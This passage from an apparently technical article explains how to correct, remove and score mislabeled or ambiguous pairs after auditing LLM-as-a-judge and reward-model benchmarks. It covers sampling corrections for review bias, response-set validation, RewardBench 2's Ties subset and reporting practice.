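Using the same procedure and reviewers for both test sets, Li and colleagues upheld 61 of the 84 JudgeBench labels that at least one judge had contradicted, but only seven of the 36 in HaluEval. The error rate in one test set is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in another.

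No audit used outside reviewers, and each paper's own authors made at least some of the decisions. This matters more for JudgeBench's exam questions, where the right answer may depend on specialist knowledge, than for HaluEval, TRUE and the statements in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where most items require a careful comparison of two texts. The most useful improvement to the audit by Li and colleagues would be to have a second, independent person check the exam questions.

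Most of the wrong labels in these audits were on single answers, while the problems found in JudgeBench pairs were mainly ambiguity. Part of this difference comes from the format. Suppose a HaluEval answer is labeled hallucinated although the evidence supports it. Reviewers who judge it alone would find a wrong label, but if they saw it next to the question's correct answer, they would call the pair ambiguous because both answers are acceptable. Error rates for single answers therefore don't carry over directly to pairs.

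## Correcting, removing and scoring pairs after an audit

When an audit ends, the test set still has its old labels. Someone has to decide what to do with each reviewed pair and how to score judges afterwards, and both decisions can change which judge looks best.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pair | The label is right, however many judges fail the pair | A stated flaw in the other answer |
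| Reverse the label | The other answer wins under the benchmark's own criterion | Two independent decisions with a reason that others can check |
| Repair the prompt or an answer | One missing detail or one faulty answer causes the problem | A fresh blinded review of the new version |
| Remove the pair | No small change would produce a clear verdict | A note of the defect and of why repair failed |
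| Move it to an ambiguous set | Both answers are acceptable, or the verdict depends on taste | Reviewers who understand the facts and still accept both answers or apply the criterion differently |

An error in the answer key doesn't always justify reversing the label. In the JudgeBench question about the hawk's prey, the key is wrong, but so are both answers, so reversing the label would only change the preferred wrong answer from 198.7 meters to 202.7. It is better to replace one answer with a solution that reaches the correct distance, 209.1 meters. The judges then have to run again, because their old verdicts were about a different pair.

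Repair also preserves the mix of subjects, which removal changes. Suppose a set has 100 math pairs and 100 knowledge pairs, and a judge scores 95% on math and 75% on knowledge, or 85% overall. Removing 30 typical knowledge pairs that are too flawed to keep raises the overall score to 86.8%, although the judge is no better at either subject. Reporting a separate score for each subject prevents this confusion.

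Reversals can also upset the balance of labels in tests of single answers. *RePOPE* (2025), which corrects a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, warns that its new labels no longer contain equal numbers of yes and no answers, which may bias accuracy. Half of the 240 audited HaluEval answers were originally labeled as supported, but nearly 60% are after the corrections, so a judge that always answers "supported" would score nearly 60%. Pairs don't have this problem if the two answers appear in random order.

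Pairs that the reviewers could not resolve should keep their old labels and be marked as unresolved, so that anyone can calculate scores with and without them.

### Why disagreement among models is not enough

Deleting every pair on which strong models reject the label, without reviewing it first, can remove more sound pairs than mislabeled ones. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, deleting all the flagged questions that GPT-5.4 checked would have removed almost three sound questions for every confirmed label error. Deleting only the questions on which the models unanimously disagreed with the key would have removed fewer, just 84 of the 1,140 flagged. But strong models can also agree on a wrong answer to a hard question, as they may have done on GPQA Diamond.

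Deleting pairs based on models' answers also makes the test circular. Suppose all of today's judges get the same 20 sound pairs wrong in a set of 1,000. If the maintainer deletes those pairs, today's judges all score higher, and a new judge that would get all 20 right receives no credit.

### The bias from reviewing only failures

Reviewers usually start with the pairs a judge failed, because those are in dispute. Suppose a set has 1,000 pairs, a random 4% of the labels are wrong, and the judge's true accuracy is 85%.

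| | Judge picks the defensible answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound label | 816 (success) | 144 (failure) | 960 |
| Wrong label | 34 (failure) | 6 (success) | 40 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The judge matches 816 + 6 = 822 labels, so it first scores 82.2%. Perfect reviewers then examine its 178 apparent failures and correct the 34 wrong labels among them, which raises the score to 85.6%. This is higher than the true 85% because the reviewers did not examine the six pairs on which the judge made the same mistake as the labeler, so those pairs still count as successes.

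An error of 0.6 points is small compared with the sampling error of about 2.2 points in either direction for a set of this size. But it always favors the judge whose failures were reviewed, and it grows with the share of mistakes that the judge and the labelers have in common. If the judge had been wrong on half of the 40 mislabeled pairs, 20 of its mistakes would have stayed hidden.

### Sampling the apparent successes

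The repair is to review a random sample of the apparent successes as well, and to let each sampled pair stand for several that nobody reviewed. If reviewers check 200 of the 822, each one stands for 822/200 = 4.11 pairs. The estimate is

estimated accuracy = (J + (S/n)·u) / N,

where J is the number of apparent failures on which the reviewers side with the judge, S is the number of apparent successes, n is how many of those the reviewers sampled, u is how many of the sampled labels they upheld, and N is the size of the whole set. With one wrong label in the sample, the estimate is (34 + 4.11 × 199) / 1,000 = 85.2%. With two, it is 84.8%.

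A sample of 200 would contain none of the six wrong labels about one time in five, and the estimate would then stay at 85.6%. That result would still make it unlikely that more than about ten wrong labels remain among the 822, so the true accuracy would probably be between 84.6% and 85.6%.

Unequal sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Suppose other strong judges failed 100 of the 822 pairs, and those 100 contain five of the six wrong labels. Reviewers can check all 100, each with a weight of 1, and a random 100 of the remaining 722, each with a weight of 7.22. They still review 200 pairs, but the typical sampling error falls from 0.43 to 0.25 points.

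Large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of sound labels would reject about two in the sample of 200. That would lower the estimate by 0.8 points, more than the bias the sample is supposed to remove. Any success a reviewer overturns therefore needs a second, independent decision.

### Comparing two judges

Correcting labels only where one judge failed is a worse problem when two judges are being compared. Suppose judges A and B are both 85% accurate and make independent mistakes. On the test above, both first score 82.2%. If reviewers correct only the wrong labels among A's failures, A rises to 85.6%. B is right on about 29 of the 34 corrected pairs and gets credit for them. But B is also right on about five of the six pairs whose labels are still wrong, and those still count as failures. B ends up with 84.6%, one point behind A, although the two are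 equally accurate.

After auditors review every pair that either judge failed, both judges score 85.1%. The small remaining error comes from wrong labels that both judges matched, and auditors can estimate it by checking a sample of the pairs both judges passed.

The HaluEval decisions that Li and colleagues published show, on real data, how reviewing only one judge's failures can change the ranking. They reviewed both judges' failures, and GPT-6 scored 98.3% to JEV's 95.8%. Had they corrected only the labels that JEV appeared to fail, JEV would have led by 97.5% to 96.7%. The whole reversal comes from four wrong labels that JEV had matched, which a review of JEV's failures alone would have missed.

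The same rule applies when a new judge joins a ranking. Its failures will include pairs that no one has reviewed, and some of those pairs will have wrong labels. Until someone checks them, the new judge is at a disadvantage against the judges whose failures were already reviewed and used to correct labels.

### Scoring ambiguous pairs

The simplest rule for a pair with two acceptable answers is to give credit for either verdict. Every judge then gets the same credit, so the pair raises all the scores without helping to compare the judges. Removing it from the calculation more accurately shows how many pairs were used to compare them. The choice matters on JudgeBench, where the reviewers were indecisive on 23 pairs. Li and colleagues replaced a label only when the human decision was decisive, and the last two rows are calculated from their decisions.

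| Scoring rule | GPT-6 | JEV | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 93.1% | 78.6% | 14.6 points |
| Decisive corrections, with old labels on indecisive pairs | 93.7% | 78.6% | 15.1 points |
| Credit for either verdict on indecisive pairs | 98.6% | 82.6% | 16.0 points |
| Indecisive pairs removed | 98.5% | 81.3% | 17.1 points |

Changing how 23 pairs are treated raises GPT-6's score by about five points but changes its lead over JEV much less. The 98.5% score is easy to misread because 21 of the 23 pairs came from the judges' failures. The other two were among the seven control pairs, each of which represents 38 of the 266 pairs that both judges passed. At that rate, about 76 of the shared successes would be ambiguous. Removing those as well would leave GPT-6 at 98% but lower JEV to 76%. Seven controls are far too few to make these numbers reliable, but they show that removing ambiguous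 pairs only from the failures can inflate a weak judge's score.

Another option is to let the judge declare a tie and make "tie" the gold label for ambiguous pairs. This tests whether the judge recognizes that neither answer is better. It also suits pairs in which both answers are unacceptable, because giving credit for choosing either one would reward the judge for endorsing a wrong answer. But a judge that always declares a tie would get a perfect score on the ambiguous set, so its score on ordinary pairs has to be reported too.

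Ties on ordinary pairs also need a scoring rule, and studies use different ones. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has judges rate four answers from 1 to 10 and counts any tie for first place as incorrect. Li and colleagues gave a reward model half credit when its scores for two answers were exactly equal, which is what guessing would earn on average. If a judge ties the right answer with one other for first place on 20 of 100 prompts, the two rules produce scores ten percentage points apart.

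A third option, for questions of taste, is to compare the judge's probabilities with the split in human verdicts. If 60% of readers prefer one answer, a well-calibrated judge would give it a probability near 60%. This keeps information that a majority label discards, but it requires many reviewers per pair, and their disagreement has to reflect differences in taste rather than reviewer error.

### Validating judges when several ratings are reasonable

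A forced choice distorts this spread when some people accept both answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the study behind the earlier formula for forced choices, proposes a four-step alternative.

1. Ask people to mark every option they consider reasonable. The marked options are called a response set.
2. For each option, calculate the share of people whose response set includes it. The shares can add up to more than 100%.
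3. Ask the judge the same question several times and calculate its shares in the same way.
4. Square the difference between the judge's share and the human share for each option, add up the squares, and average the totals over all items. A lower result is better.

For example, suppose ten reviewers look at a pair. Five accept only answer 1, two accept only answer 2, and three accept both. Answer 1 then has a share of 0.8 and answer 2 a share of 0.5.

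| Judge's behavior | Share for answer 1 | Share for answer 2 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually accepts answer 1, sometimes answer 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Always accepts only answer 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.29 |
| Always accepts both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

If the three flexible reviewers had to choose and all picked answer 1, the majority label would be answer 1. A judge that always picked answer 1 would then look perfect, even though half the reviewers found answer 2 acceptable.

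The study tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the factual consistency of summaries and the toxicity of comments. For each way of measuring agreement with people, the researchers picked the judge that scored highest. They then checked how well that judge worked for practical uses, such as filtering out bad content or estimating how common it is. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

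This happened because judges and people resolve doubtful cases differently. In a version of the study with eight models, Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. For summary fluency, the estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. On toxicity, Mistral Small was the best judge by the response-set standard, but forced-choice validation ranked it seventh of eight and put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

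However, the researchers did not collect response sets from people. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a rate at which people who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, and repeated the experiment with different rates. They also used response sets to define success in the practical jobs, which favors measures based on response sets. The study is convincing evidence that forced choices can select the wrong judge, but weaker evidence of how often that happens with real reviewers.

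Their advice is still practical for pairs. The best solution is to give raters a tie option with clear instructions on when to use it, so that the data shows who accepts both answers. If a large forced-choice dataset already exists, a small supplement may be enough. In the simulations, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for all items.

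### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Most benchmarks have no pairs with several right answers, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts of this kind in a subset called Ties. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A good reward model should rank every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

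The score combines two tests. The first checks whether all correct answers score higher than all incorrect ones, and the second checks whether the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. In the invented scores below, the margin is the distance from the lowest-scoring correct answer to the highest-scoring incorrect one.

| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (incorrect) | Margin | Spread |
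|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both models pass the first test, but only model A passes the second. In reinforcement learning, model B would reward a chatbot more for switching from violet to red than for switching from brown to violet, and so teach the chatbot to repeat one favorite answer.

Models rank differently on Ties than they do overall. Of the models that Malik and colleagues list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score, 84.1, but it scored 81.2 on Ties, where two other models passed 90. Training data also has a large effect on Ties scores. Reward models built on the same version of Qwen scored 56.0 and 62.4 with two different sets of training data, and 87.6 with both sets combined.

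The overall score is an unweighted average of six subsets, so each Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as a prompt from the largest subset. Many studies leave Ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting, and Li and colleagues exclude it because their judges return a single choice. The Ties method works best with judges that score each answer separately. It also needs answers that are clearly correct or incorrect, so it can't determine how far apart the scores of two decent condolence letters should be.

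### Agreement with wrong labels as a warning

A judge that evaluates answers on their merits should usually disagree with the labels an audit found to be wrong, so a judge that matches them unusually often may have learned the benchmark's labels.

Land and Bikel found one such case among the six reward models in their study. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Random guessing would match at most half of those labels, so it can't explain the 78%. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a difference of 40 percentage points on those items would add two points to the model's score.

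Land and Bikel consider two explanations. One is accidental contamination, meaning that test items or close copies were in the training data. Skywork's developers trained the model on 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources. The other explanation is over-optimization for particular benchmarks. Published benchmarks influence the synthetic data that developers create and the model versions they choose to release, so a model can learn patterns specific to a benchmark without training on its items. Skywork released the training data for an earlier generation but not for V2, so Land and Bikel could not check for overlap. They call the result a screening signal and do not treat it as proof.

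A model may also share a benchmark's labeling rule for legitimate reasons. Many flagged labels in RM-Bench favor a short accurate answer over a fuller one with a small error, and a reward model trained not to favor longer answers would match them. That explanation seems unlikely here. Li and colleagues tested a sibling model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on the RM-Bench pairs in which the flawed answer has a more elaborate style, and it scored 70.6%, well below JEV and GPT-6. But the sibling has a different base model, and the test covered other subjects as well as chat.

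Arbitrary labels, such as those on pairs whose two answers are equally correct, are the best test of whether a judge is familiar with the benchmark. No sensible preference predicts these labels, so a judge that hasn't seen them should match about half. The chance of matching 18 or more out of 20 by luck is about one in 5,000. A judge with a suspicious result should be tested on new pairs, made in the same way but never published. If its lead disappears on them, its old score depended on familiarity with the benchmark.

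### What to publish

Each judge's corrected score should appear next to its original score, as in the comparison by Nahum and colleagues, so that readers can see how much of a result depends on the review. Li and colleagues describe their corrected accuracy as "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy", which is the right description when reviewers have examined mainly the disputed items.

The report should also count the pairs by outcome at every stage. Berriche and colleagues give the number of questions flagged, the number checked, and how many of those had correct keys, wrong keys, no correct answer or an uncertain status. They also state that their 23.8% is the share of checked, flagged questions with a wrong key, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 26.6%. Someone who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it for the error rate of all 48,662 questions.

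Confidence intervals for judges' scores should account for the fact that pairs sharing a prompt are not independent. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of source questions, kept all items from the same question together, and recalculated the scores each time. Keeping items together matters most for sets like RM-Bench, where one prompt supplies nine pairs. These intervals do not reflect reviewers' mistakes. A simple supplement is to recalculate the scores from each reviewer's original decisions and report the range.

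Reviewers' reasons should also be public, so that others can challenge a reversal without repeating the whole audit. Li and colleagues released their protocol, the reviewers' sheets, their analysis code and a log of changes to the plan. Readers know from the log that a model replaced the second human reviewer.

Every change to the test set needs a new version number, and the old labels should remain available. *Beyond Rubrics* reports 1,763 items in RewardBench 2 excluding the Ties subset, while *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* reports 1,753, with one fewer item on precise instructions and nine fewer on safety. Ten items can shift a score by half a point, which is enough to reorder closely matched judges. A version number and a list of item identifiers would show whether two studies used the same test.
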